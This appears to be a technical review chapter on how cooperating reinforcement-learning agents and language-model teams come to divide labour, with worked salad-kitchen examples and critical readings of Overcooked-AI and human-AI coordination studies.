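The cooks can split the work only if something distinguishes them. If both chose independently with the same probability *p*, the expected reward would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.5. Two copies of one program can do better if they receive different inputs, such as their own positions in the kitchen.

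A shared reward also creates the problem of *credit assignment*, working out whose actions earned the reward. When both cooks go for the tomato and get nothing, the reward does not show which of them should have gone the other way. Each cook can learn the value of its own choices only by averaging over many episodes, during which its partner's behaviour is also changing.

*Individual Specialization in Multi-Task Environments with Multiagent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini, Solé and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) illustrates this difficulty in an early experiment, which trained agents to carry resources from one area to a second and then to a third. With one algorithm, a shared schedule gradually reduced the randomness of all the agents' actions to almost nothing. The agents became predictable at the same time, and their total reward dropped until they adjusted to each other. With another algorithm,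 each agent's randomness changed separately and learning was much more stable. Gasparrini and colleagues blame the shared schedule, but the first algorithm also replayed old experiences, which may have involved partners that had since changed their behaviour. Each agent also earned its own reward, so the experiment was not a pure case of teamwork.

In the two-cook example, a split is almost inevitable because duplicated effort earns nothing. Duplication is often less wasteful than that. Suppose Ada and Ben have to make many salads from an unlimited supply of food and never block each other. One cook working alone needs 12 steps per salad, six to fetch the tomato and six to fetch the lettuce. If each makes whole salads, they finish two every 12 steps. If Ada fetches only tomatoes and Ben only lettuces, they finish one every six steps, which is the same rate, so a shared reward gives them no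 reason to prefer either arrangement.

A bottleneck changes this. If only one cook at a time can use the tomato knife and chopping takes several steps, two cooks who each make whole salads will sometimes have to wait for each other unless they stagger their trips. If they specialise, neither has to wait for the knife because only one of them uses it.

### Measuring specialisation

Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, measure specialisation as the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) between agents. For each agent, they count how often it performed each sub-task and divide by the total. This gives the frequencies *P*₁ and *P*₂, whose average is *M*. For two agents,

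JSD = ½ Σ *P*₁(*τ*) log₂[*P*₁(*τ*)/*M*(*τ*)] + ½ Σ *P*₂(*τ*) log₂[*P*₂(*τ*)/*M*(*τ*)]

where both sums run over the sub-tasks *τ*. The result is 0 if the agents do everything equally often and 1 if they have no sub-task in common.

Suppose that over ten salads Ada chops the tomato eight times and the lettuce twice, while Ben does the reverse. Their frequencies are 0.8/0.2 and 0.2/0.8, and the average is 0.5/0.5. Ada's sum is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278. Ben's is the same, so the JSD is about 0.28 bits. It is this low even though each cook keeps to their usual food 80% of the time, because the scale is not linear. Frequencies of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 give 0.53 bits, while 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6 give only 0.03.

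The number is also the average amount of information, in bits, that an observer gains about the sub-task from knowing which cook is acting. Here, the observer can start with a probability of 0.80 that Ada will chop the tomato, instead of 0.50. With *β* = 1, her first step left then raises the probability to 0.97 instead of 0.88.

Gasparrini and colleagues used a simpler measure. They took the difference between the number of times an agent performed each of two tasks and divided it by the total. Ada and Ben would both score 0.6, but they would also both score 0.6 if each chopped the tomato eight times out of ten, even though their habits would then be the same and their JSD would be 0. By this measure, six agents specialised more than two did, and the two shared both tasks fairly evenly. These preliminary results show that individual agents became less versatile, but they don't establish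 that the agents complemented each other.

The JSD can also miss division of labour. If Ada and Ben swap foods after every salad, each cook's long-run frequencies are 0.5/0.5 and the JSD is 0, even though they fully divide the work on every salad. A low score therefore does not show that the cooks duplicate each other's work. The score also depends on which actions the researchers count, and with more than two agents its maximum is above 1 (about 1.58 for three).

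### Predicting when agents will specialise

In computing, *Amdahl's Law* describes how much faster a job becomes when more processors work on it. The gain is limited because some parts have to run one after another:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the fraction of the job that can be accelerated, *s* is how many times faster that fraction becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole job.

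Mieczkowski and colleagues adapted the law to agents in a kitchen, building on a version they had used to predict idleness in human teams. They divide the job into sub-tasks. Sub-task *i* takes a fraction *f*(*i*) of the total time, and at most *B*ᵢ agents can work on it at once. Adding an *N*th agent speeds up that sub-task by

*s*ᵢ = min(*N*, *B*ᵢ) / min(*N* − 1, *B*ᵢ)

and the job as a whole by

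*S* = 1 / Σ (*f*(*i*) / *s*ᵢ)

Suppose cooking takes 40% of the time and there is one pot. A second agent can't speed up the cooking, so *s* is 1 for that part. Two agents can split the remaining 60% evenly, so *s* is 2 there. The overall speed-up is 1/(0.4/1 + 0.6/2) = 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.43. With a second pot, the overall speed-up would be 2.

*S* is the benefit of adding a second generalist, an agent that makes whole soups alone. When *S* is low, Mieczkowski and colleagues expect agents to do better by specialising, such as one bringing ingredients and the other serving. But the formula does not include how fast such specialists would be, so a low *S* shows only that generalists gain little from working in parallel. The formula also assumes that sub-tasks do not overlap, whereas in a real kitchen one cook can fetch the next onions while a soup is cooking.

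To apply the formula to Overcooked-AI, the researchers estimate most of the fractions from walking distances and count cooking as 10 steps. The capacity *B*ᵢ depends on the number of workstations and on whether the route is congested. They measure congestion by how many shortest paths between points in the kitchen use the same passages.

The law extends to larger teams, but the fractions need updating. With three agents, one pot and room for everyone elsewhere, the original fractions give a further speed-up of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.5) = 1.25. But once two agents are at work, cooking takes up 57% of the shorter total time instead of 40%. With the new fractions, the further speed-up from a third agent is only 1.17, which agrees with the original law.

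### Testing the prediction in simulated kitchens

In their first experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 Overcooked-AI kitchens with different layouts, workstations and recipes. They trained each pair five times from different random starting points and analysed the version that earned the most reward. They did not assign roles or reward the agents for differing from each other.

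Nearly half of the pairs were almost completely specialised, with a JSD above 0.9, and 22.3% were almost pure generalists, with a JSD below 0.1. Factors that make it harder to work in parallel generally increased specialisation.

| Feature of the kitchen | Average JSD |
|---|---|
| One pot | 0.77 |
| Two pots | 0.57 |
| Few spatial bottlenecks | 0.61 |
| Medium | 0.69 |
| Many | 0.86 |
| One ingredient in the recipe | 0.54 |
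| Two ingredients | 0.73 |
| Three ingredients | 0.67 |

The recipe result is harder to interpret than the others. Soups made only of onions averaged between 0.56 and 0.65, however many onions they needed, while the two recipes that included a tomato averaged 0.82 and 0.77. A second ingredient may encourage agents to specialise, but it also adds two actions to the list used for the JSD, picking up tomatoes and putting them in the pot, which gives the agents another way to differ.

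Across all the kitchens, predicted speed-up and specialisation had a correlation of about −0.49, a moderate relationship in the expected direction. Using the predicted speed-up to classify pairs as specialists or generalists was right 74.2% of the time, but about 74.9% of the pairs were specialists, so always answering "specialist" would have done just as well.

Larger kitchens also produced more specialisation, even after the researchers accounted for bottlenecks. They therefore ran a second experiment using only five-by-five kitchens, in which they varied the position of the counters and the number of pots but kept the distances between workstations similar. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier reached 90.9% accuracy. Only 58% of these pairs were specialists, so the classifier did much better than always guessing the same answer. However, the test set was probably tiny,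 because the reported scores are exactly what ten correct answers out of eleven would give.

The number of pots had a large effect in these small kitchens. Pairs with one pot had an average JSD of 0.68, compared with 0.28 for pairs with two. Most counter arrangements made little difference. Five of the six layouts averaged between 0.30 and 0.40, while the one with a long divider averaged 0.75. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a scarce workstation leads to specialisation, but weaker evidence about obstacles in general.

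In the third experiment, the researchers tested the effect of size by enlarging a kitchen in seven stages without changing the best strategy. In one version the agents could explore the added space, and in the other they could not enter it, although it still made their input larger. The table compares the smallest kitchen with the largest.

| Recipe and added space | JSD, smallest → largest | Reward, smallest → largest |
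|---|---|---|
| Three onions, accessible | 0.31 → 0.75 | 13.7 → 6.7 |
| Three onions, inaccessible | 0.31 → 0.71 | 13.7 → 6.5 |
| One onion, accessible | 0.75 → 1.00 | 24.8 → 24.3 |
| One onion, inaccessible | 0.75 → 0.58 | 24.8 → 26.3 |

For three-onion soup, the best strategy was for both agents to do everything, but in large kitchens they tended to specialise and earned much less. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising makes learning easier, because an agent that only serves soup has fewer routes and actions to learn. Once both agents have specialised, neither can improve much by changing its behaviour alone.

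The evidence that agents specialise more in larger kitchens is clearest when they can explore the added space. With one-onion soup, agents specialised more in larger accessible kitchens without any reliable loss of reward. When agents could not enter the added space, every enlarged kitchen for three-onion soup had a higher average JSD than the smallest one, but specialisation did not rise steadily with size. Some trained pairs took no useful actions, so several averages come from only five to seven runs.

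An observer can be wrong to assume that trained agents divide the work in the best possible way. Two agents may keep to separate sub-tasks because the kitchen requires it or because they never learned a better arrangement, and their movements can look the same in both cases.

During the first quarter of training, the researchers gave each agent extra rewards for useful actions such as adding an ingredient or serving a soup. These rewards partly defined the sub-tasks but did not specify which agent should do them, so the division of labour was not built in.

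### Building roles into the training method

Some training methods encourage specialisation directly. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite two examples from 2020, ROMA and RODE. ROMA gives each agent a learned role variable, a set of numbers that influences how it acts. RODE groups actions into roles, so an agent with a given role chooses from a shorter list. In a kitchen with dozens of possible actions, a shorter list can make learning much easier.

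Such a role can help an observer who knows which actions it permits. If Ada's role allows only actions that involve tomatoes, the observer can tell before she moves that she won't handle the lettuce. But the role variable does not describe a sub-task, because "Role 2" might correspond to chopping tomatoes, staying in the left half of the kitchen or moving first, and all three could produce the same behaviour during training.

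One way to tell whether Ada's role concerns the food or the place is to swap the tomato and the lettuce. If she follows the tomato to the right, her role concerns the food. If she stays on the left and chops the lettuce, it concerns the place. Another test is to give Ben the value of Ada's role variable and see whether he takes over her work. These tests require access to the kitchen or to the program. An observer who only watches can't see the variable and has to infer a role from behaviour, as with any other agent.

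Other methods reward agents for behaving differently. The simplest adds a bonus proportional to the JSD to the team's reward. Suppose two generalists would earn 100 and two specialists 95. A bonus of 10 × JSD raises the specialists' total to 105 and leaves the generalists at 100, so training favours the team that does worse at the task. Because the bonus can produce specialisation by itself, finding specialisation in such a team does not show that the job required it. If the bonus depends on low-level movements instead of sub-tasks, agents can earn it by taking different routes to do the same work.

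Mieczkowski and colleagues propose changing the environment instead of the training method. Removing a pot makes agents more likely to specialise. An observer can also count the pots and use the number as evidence of how likely specialisation is.

### Roles in teams of language models

Designers of language-model teams often assign roles in the prompt, for example by telling one copy of a model to write code and another to test it. An observer who has read the prompt has little left to infer about roles. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to choose the roles in its own teams.

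One copy of the model acts as chief executive. It reads the task, chooses up to eight specialists to hire, and writes a job title and description for each. The specialists are also copies of the model. They share files and a message board, and can read each other's work. All the copies have the same weights, so they differ only in their instructions and in what they have since seen and done.

Training uses one reward for the whole organisation and does not estimate each member's contribution. If an organisation does better than others on the same task, training reinforces everything its members wrote, including the executive's hiring decisions. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile, because without one, a single agent that eventually got the same result would receive the same reward as a fast team.

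Over 200 training steps, lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% of hires in tasks that involved building software from scratch. Building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while verification roles rose by 13.5. The share of plans that split the construction of the software by component fell from 71% to 36%, and the share with one main builder supported by testers and reviewers rose from 22% to 49%.

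The organisations moved from dividing a product into pieces to dividing the work by type, possibly because separately built pieces are hard to fit together, which would make shared code a bottleneck like a single pot. Zarov and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that members of larger teams spent more of their time coordinating, from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight. The amount of code grew more slowly than the team. With eight specialists instead of one, the fitted trend gives about 1.9 times as much code on tasks with a fixed specification and 3.9 times on open-ended ones. Lines of code are a crude measure of output, and the count of specialists leaves out the executive, which may explain part of the shortfall.

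The specialists' job titles were an imperfect guide to their work. The lead engineer did most of the building, though an observer who relied on the title would have expected it to supervise. Leads used tools for production work twice as often as the other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their actions on coordination, compared with 31% for the rest. Other specialists read a lead's record of work 15 times as often as they read another colleague's.

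The designers built in some of this division of labour. They supplied the executive, the hiring tools and the practice of giving each specialist a role, and they penalised organisations that hired too few agents. Before the main training, they also fine-tuned the model on 38,374 examples generated by another model, GLM-5.2. The ideas of a lead engineer and a code reviewer probably came from text written by people. Zarov and colleagues acknowledge that the imposed hierarchy and the earlier training may have influenced their findings. The collective reward therefore did not create the roles from nothing, but there is a stronger case that it changed how often the executive used them.

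The time limit also rose during training, from two hours to just over five, so some of the change could be a response to longer tasks. But the share of lead roles rose from about 2% to 8.2% on a separate benchmark with a constant 12-hour limit, which makes it more likely that the model had learned a general preference.

The effect of the division of labour on results is less clear. Teams with up to eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks and scored an average of 3.6 points higher across all 16. On the benchmarks where the team did better and both comparisons were possible, a single agent allowed to write as much text as the team achieved about four fifths of the gain. The team's main advantage was speed, as it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. It did worse than the single agent on two of the three software benchmarks in that comparison, even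 though its roles had changed most on software tasks. Zarov and colleagues also did not train a model for single-agent work only with the same computing power, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training with collective rewards.

Language models can also form roles without being trained to. Zarov and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic gave a hundred copies of Claude Opus 5.5 only messaging tools. About a dozen copies became intermediate leaders on a task that required formal mathematics, but the team stayed flat on a task that involved a knowledge base. Copies of the same model can therefore organise themselves differently depending on the task, as the agents in Overcooked-AI did.

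A claim about role formation also depends on whether the measure compares the agents with each other. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 language-model agents, with two families of six and six agents without relatives, that divided their labour among three resources for 30 rounds. They report that stable specialisation emerged without central coordination, with a "lock-in" score of 0.972 when all agents started with equal skills and 0.985 when each group started better at a different resource.

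In the second condition, the researchers built in the differences between groups from the start. Agents also automatically become more skilled at work they repeat. The score stayed just as high when the researchers removed the parts of the program that modelled emotions, ethics and social identity. They conclude that this stability comes mostly from the language model.

A more basic problem with the score is that, under one of the two definitions Ji and colleagues give, 18 identical generalists would score higher than a village of complete specialists. This definition compares how an agent divides its labour with how its skills are distributed. An agent that starts with equal skills and divides its time evenly among all three resources gets a perfect score of 1 throughout, while an agent that works on only one resource starts at 0.58 and reaches 0.996 after 30 rounds.

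The other definition compares an agent's skills with what it likes to consume, which also does not show whether agents do different jobs. High scores are therefore compatible with stable habits but are not evidence of a division of labour. Calculating the JSD from the agents' labour records would test for a division of labour directly, because 18 identical generalists would score 0.

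## Division of labour with agents trained to work with people

Suppose Ben is a program that learned in self-play to always take the lettuce. Ada is now a person equally likely to go for either food, and both cooks set off at once. If she takes the tomato, both foods are chopped at step 3. If she goes for the lettuce too, they meet at the right end, and one of them has to walk six steps back to the tomato, arriving at step 9.

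| What Ben does | Steps if Ada takes the tomato | Steps if Ada takes the lettuce | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes for the lettuce | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Sets off right, turns back if Ada goes right too | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Waits one step, then takes the other food | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Ben's training partner always took the tomato, so Ben needed three steps whether or not he knew how to turn back. Self-play therefore gave him no reason to learn to turn back. Researchers have tried to solve this mainly by changing an agent's training partners.

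### How self-play agents failed with people

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of the five original Overcooked-AI kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a network on each half to choose the action a person would choose in the same situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. They used one network to train agents and the other, the *human proxy*, in place of a person in tests.

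Some agents trained in self-play, some in a population of agents that learned alongside each other, and some with an imitation of human play as their partner. The self-play and population agents did very well with their usual partners but scored much lower with the human proxy, and struggled even to match the imitation's score with it. The agents that had trained with the imitation did considerably better with the proxy.

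Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation earned more than both others in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than when the agents played with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues speculate that the agents' habits explain much of the lost reward. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, and the self-play agents used only the top one. When a person filled the bottom pot instead, the agent waited for them to deliver a soup from the top. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually relied on everyone going the same way round for a given part of the job. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person moved aside.

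People also adapted to the agents. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population agents always carried soup to the serving counter by the same route, even when a person was in the way, and people learned to keep that route clear. The human proxy could not learn, which may be why these agents did relatively better with people than with the proxy.

### Training with a model of human play

The agent trained with the imitation divided the work more flexibly and used both pots. In Coordination Ring, it took the shorter route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, even if a person was in the way. When bringing onions, though, it tended to go round in the direction the person had chosen.

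In the salad kitchen, Ben could also learn from an imitation how common each habit is. If people took the tomato in 70% of the recordings, he would need 3.6 steps on average if he set off to the right and turned back when necessary, 4 if he waited, and 4.8 if he always went for the lettuce.

Training an agent with an imitation of a person does not guarantee that the agent and its partner will divide the work fairly or sensibly. From one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, training worked poorly, and the agent left most of the hard work to its partner. The agent also had less of an advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the imitation played badly. Because the imitation never learned during a game, the agent could not discover that people learn as they play.

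Better imitations of people could help with some of this. Ordinary behaviour cloning predicts an action from the current situation, but two people in the same situation may have different intentions. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) adds a short internal description of what the simulated person is trying to do, which the program updates at intervals and uses to choose actions. In Overcooked-AI, these imitations earned more reward than those produced by other behaviour-cloning methods, but their partners were human proxies, not people.

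The 2019 results had another possible explanation. The imitation behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent may have benefited from more varied situations, regardless of how humanlike its partner was. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because training agents in a population had not helped. But agents that learn alongside each other tend to settle on the same habits, so that population may not have been varied enough to test the idea.

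### Training with varied partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) tested a more varied population with a method called *Fictitious Co-Play*. The researchers first trained 32 pairs of identical agents separately, so that different pairs could settle on different habits. They saved three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then trained with all 96 versions. Because these partners no longer learned, the new agent had to adjust to them.

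The researchers then removed the untrained and half-trained versions to see how much they mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered in 540 steps across five kitchens. The agent's partners in this test were all simulated, and it had not trained with any of them.

| Partner | All versions in training | Fully trained versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
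| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An untrained agent acts almost at random, so the new agent must have done nearly all the work in those 8.6 deliveries. After training only with experts, it delivered one soup. It had presumably learned to do its own share and leave the rest to its partner, but the untrained partner never did the rest. The same thing would happen to Ben if Ada stood still. He could chop both foods himself in nine steps, but only if he had learned that the tomato was sometimes his job.

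This comparison removed untrained and half-trained partners together, so it does not show how much each contributed. Adding agents with different network designs to the population raised the score with the human proxy from 4.7 to 7.0 when the earlier versions were absent, but did not help when they were present.

In a study with 114 people, agents trained this way scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in an ordinary population, or with a model of human play, and people preferred them as partners. The method used no human data, which makes Carroll and colleagues' alternative explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019. An agent can apparently learn to share work with people by training with enough different partners, even if none of them imitates a person.

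A person may play well but insist on doing certain jobs, unlike a half-trained partner, which is unreliable at everything. Hidden-Utility Self-Play, the method in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), is meant to prepare agents for such people. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) write in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* that the method represents human biases as hidden reward functions. A simulated partner acts on preferences that the learning agent cannot see but has to allow for.

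For example, suppose Ada starts two steps to the right of the middle. She should take the lettuce, which is one step away, while Ben takes the tomato, so that both foods are chopped by step 3. But if she gets a private bonus for chopping tomatoes that is worth more than two steps to her, she will walk five steps to the tomato instead. Ben's best response is then to take the lettuce, so that both foods are chopped by step 5. If he insists on the efficient division and chops the tomato first, Ada has to turn back for the lettuce, and both foods aren't chopped until step 7.

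The two kinds of partner also require different changes to an observer's model. A half-trained partner resembles an agent with a low *β*, whose individual steps are weak evidence of its sub-task. A partner with a hidden preference can have a high *β*, so its steps are informative, but the observer needs a different prior over its sub-tasks.

### Partners who adapt in turn

All the simulated partners so far follow rules that they learned or received in advance and that do not involve working out what Ben wants. A person watches him and responds. If both cooks wait to see what the other does, neither starts, and if both switch food to avoid a clash, they clash again. *NestRL* (2026) deals with this by training agents in levels:

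- *Level 0* agents are handwritten programs that act without considering their partner.
- *Level 1* agents train with level 0 agents and have to find out what each of them is making.
- *Level 2* agents train with level 1 agents, which no longer learn but still respond to what their partner does.

The researchers used a kitchen in which two cooks can make any of three salads but cannot talk to each other. Each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side, so the cooks succeed only if they choose the same salad.

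Agents at different levels took on different roles. With a level 0 partner, the level 1 agent waited for its partner to commit to a salad first in 85.5% of episodes. The level 2 agent had trained with partners who waited, so it learned to go first, and did so in 79.6% of episodes. When it went first, its partner adopted its choice 84% of the time. Agents trained by other methods went first in only 23% to 46% of episodes, and the cooks often got stuck.

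When each partner could make only some of the salads, the level 2 agent picked up one ingredient and held it. A partner that could make the matching salad fetched the other ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for a partner that could not. Holding the ingredient therefore produced evidence about which salads the partner could make, but the agent did not always use this evidence well. When its first choice was unsuitable, it switched in 61% of episodes to a salad the partner could make, and only 21% of those episodes succeeded. Its overall success rate was still 77%, so most of its successes came from episodes in which the first choice was suitable.

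In the version where every partner could make every salad, the level 2 agent succeeded in 82% of episodes with new level 1 partners, compared with 63% for the same network trained only with level 0 partners. The researchers also retrained five existing kinds of agent in levels, and all improved. Three did better than the new agent, and the best reached 92%. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the training partners rather than the design of the network.

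Training in levels is also meant to prevent private signals, such as a pointless step to the left that only a long-standing partner would understand. Agents that had learned alongside each other succeeded in every episode together but in only 18.75% with unfamiliar partners. These unfamiliar pairs often failed even when both agents had learned to make the same salad. For agents trained in levels, the success rate fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points.

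*NestRL* includes a proof that such signals cannot develop under certain conditions. One is that a single agent could do as well with every training partner as it would if it knew in advance which partner it would meet. The salad kitchen does not meet this condition, because no habit in the table at the start of this section takes three steps in both cases. The condition is easier to meet in games where a short delay does not matter.

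All these results come from simulated partners. In a separate study, 25 people played two rounds of five episodes with the level 2 agent and two with PACE, an existing method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. Teams with the level 2 agent delivered the salad in 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE. The level 2 agent's delivery rate also rose over the five episodes of a round, while PACE's stayed flat. The researchers attribute the rise to the agent adapting to the person. But people were also learning how the agent behaved, and the counts with simulated partners suggest that the agent tends to lead, so the person may have done much of the adapting.

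### Learning separate responses to different partners

An agent trained with many partners may still learn a single compromise that works tolerably with all of them. Ahmad and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing the agent into a manager and a controller. The manager has a memory and chooses among five or six numbered "skills" based on how the game has gone so far. The controller carries out the chosen skill until the manager changes it. The agent has to learn what behaviour each number stands for.

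Without further encouragement, all the skills tend to become the same. The controller therefore receives a bonus for acting differently under different skills:

*r* = KL(*π*(· | *s*, *z*) ‖ *π*(· | *s*))

Here *π*(· | *s*, *z*) gives the probability of each action in state *s* under skill *z*, and *π*(· | *s*) is the average over all skills, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose them. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. The bonus averaged over the skills is the JSD between one agent's skills, instead of between the members of a team. It is 0 if all the skills are the same.

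The only information the formula contains about the partner is the partner's position, which is part of the state. It makes Ben's skills different from one another, but it does not make them useful responses to Ada. He has to learn from the reward for soup which skill works best with which partner.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the agent with simulated self-play partners, a human proxy and 24 people. The people also played with HiPT, an earlier agent that has skills but no such bonus. The table gives the average reward with the proxy and with people.

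| Kitchen | Proxy: Fictitious Co-Play | Proxy: new agent | People: HiPT | People: new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 119 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 80 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 79 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 31 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

Of the agents that people played with, HiPT did best in every kitchen. The paper reports a gain of 22% to 47%, but the averages in its table imply 30% to 75%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. People did not play with Fictitious Co-Play, which had done better than HiPT in all five kitchens when paired with the proxy.

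To learn what the skills were for, the researchers looked at recorded games with people in two kitchens. In Cramped Room, the agent used different skills when the person fetched plates from different sides. In Coordination Ring, people went round clockwise or anticlockwise, and the agent had to match its movements to their choice. This suggests the manager distinguished between some human habits. But a skill is a label for the agent's own response, and the same response might suit several of the partner's possible sub-tasks. Ben might use "skill 3" whenever Ada goes left, whether she wants the tomato or is just making room for him.

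### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

If the foods change places from one salad to the next, Ben can no longer rely on going right, but he can still learn to rely on always taking the lettuce. Varying the kitchen therefore removes some habits and leaves others. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) illustrates this with a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. Self-play agents trained with many arrangements of the goals could handle new arrangements but did less well with new partners.

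The researchers therefore varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained self-play agents in many automatically generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each agent. A new agent then trained with all the versions of six of these agents, across the same range of kitchens. It also had to predict the next state of the kitchen from what had happened so far and its own next action. To predict correctly, it needed to know where its partner would go as well as how the kitchen worked.

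Seventy-three people played in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, for 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent. The new agent earned the highest average reward in both kitchens, although it had never trained in either and four of the other five kinds had. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

This success does not seem to depend on having the most varied partners. The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how differently the members of each training population acted in the same situation. Across the five original kitchens, it averaged 0.30 for the new method, 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for a method designed to produce varied partners. The range of kitchens and the prediction task probably made up for the difference. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered the agent's scores with unfamiliar simulated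 partners.

#### Does the agent know what its partner will do next?

The researchers also used the predicted next state to work out which way the agent expected its partner to move. The agent's predictions were well above chance for simulated partners and above chance for people. It predicted people more accurately in games with higher scores, possibly because skilled players are more consistent.

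Predicting a partner's next step does not require knowing its sub-task, and the researchers conclude that the agent's memory represents a partner's general level of skill more than the details of what it intends to do. Using this memory, a classifier could identify whether a simulated partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with people, the people it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, but the relationship was loose.

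The researchers also tested whether the agent acted on this information. They collected 8,000 games with partners at each stage of training and selected situations that had occurred more than ten times with each. In these situations, they measured how much the agent's choice of action depended on the partner's stage. They then shuffled the stage labels 1,000 times and repeated the calculation. The dependence was larger with the real labels than with the shuffled ones for every agent in all five kitchens.

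In one example, the agent divides the work differently depending on how well its partner was trained. The agent is holding an onion in Coordination Ring, where the upper pot needs one more onion and the right-hand pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, it tends to put the onion in the right-hand pot, which is closer, and its partner can be expected to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself. The situation is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the agent has already seen its partner do. This test used only simulated partners.

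### When people and agents can read each other

In an earlier experiment, Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the work each partner did (*Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, 2024). Participants made burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In some games the agent had a theory-of-mind module, which every 75 steps wrote a short description of the person's habits, such as "prefers to prepare ingredients first", and suggested how the agent should adjust. In other games the module was off. Participants knew that there were two agents but not how they differed.

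The researchers also varied who could send messages. People sent theirs by clicking buttons such as "We need beef", and the agent wrote sentences of up to ten words. The table gives the average of each participant's best score in three games, for the 68 people with usable data.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Agent only | 168.5 | 169.7 |
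| Person only | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module did not significantly change the score. Teams did best when nobody could send messages and worst when both could. Nearly all participants who could send messages averaged less than one message per game, and participants said that writing messages distracted them from cooking. Most of those who could receive messages found them hard to follow during play, so they watched what the agent did instead.

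To find out who did the work, Zhang and colleagues counted the main events behind each delivered burger, such as cooking the beef, chopping the lettuce, fetching a plate and serving. The agent's *contribution rate* is its share of these events. The module raised this rate by 2 percentage points, a small but statistically significant change. People also felt better understood when the module was on. Many said they judged this by whether the agent complemented their actions and avoided repeating the same jobs.

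A contribution rate measures how much of the work each partner does, but not which jobs they do. If Ada always chops the tomato and Ben the lettuce, each contributes 50%, and the same is true if they swap every time or choose at random. A better division of labour could therefore explain the increase of 2 points, but so could an agent that worked a little faster.

The module appeared more useful in a preliminary test with a fixed, rule-based partner, where the average score was 136 with it and 115.5 without it. That test had only ten games per version, and the difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it may be due to chance. If the benefit is real, people may have hidden it in the main experiment by compensating for the agent without the module.

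### Who is adapting to whom

If Ada and Ben never go for the same food, Ben may be inferring her sub-task, or Ada may have learned his habit. A good score does not show which is happening. The pair can even score better when Ben infers nothing, because once Ada knows his habit they need only three steps, one fewer than if he waits to see where she goes.

Some of the evidence shows that agents can adapt. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play's simulated tests had stopped learning, so they could not have learned the new agent's habits between games. The shuffled-label test in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* gives stronger evidence, because it connects the agent's choices to its experience of a particular partner. The evidence from tests with people is weaker, and some of it suggests that people adapt to the agents instead. Carroll and colleagues saw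 people make room for agents that never changed their route, and participants in the burger kitchen described working out the agent's plans from its actions.

An experimenter can separate the two explanations by controlling one partner and watching the other.

| Test | If Ben infers Ada's sub-task | If Ada has learned Ben's habit |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Ada privately which food to take, chosen at random | Ben takes the other food | Ben takes the lettuce anyway, and they clash half the time |
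| Replace Ben with a recording of his earlier movements | They start to clash when Ada varies her choice | Nothing changes |
| Replace Ada with someone new | They work well from the first salad | They clash until the newcomer learns |
| Clear Ben's memory after several salads | Any improvement that depended on his experience disappears | The improvement remains |

Telling Ada what to do is the most direct of these tests, because it prevents her from simply taking whichever food Ben leaves. If he then takes the other food in nine salads out of ten, he must be inferring her task from her behaviour. The test is valid only if he commits to a food before she picks anything up.

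Even without instructions, the order in which the cooks commit helps show who is following, but it is not enough on its own. In *NestRL*, the level 2 agent usually went first and its simulated partner usually made the same choice, which suggests that the partner was following. A follower's choice also has to change when the leader's does, so Ben is not following Ada if he moves second but always goes right.

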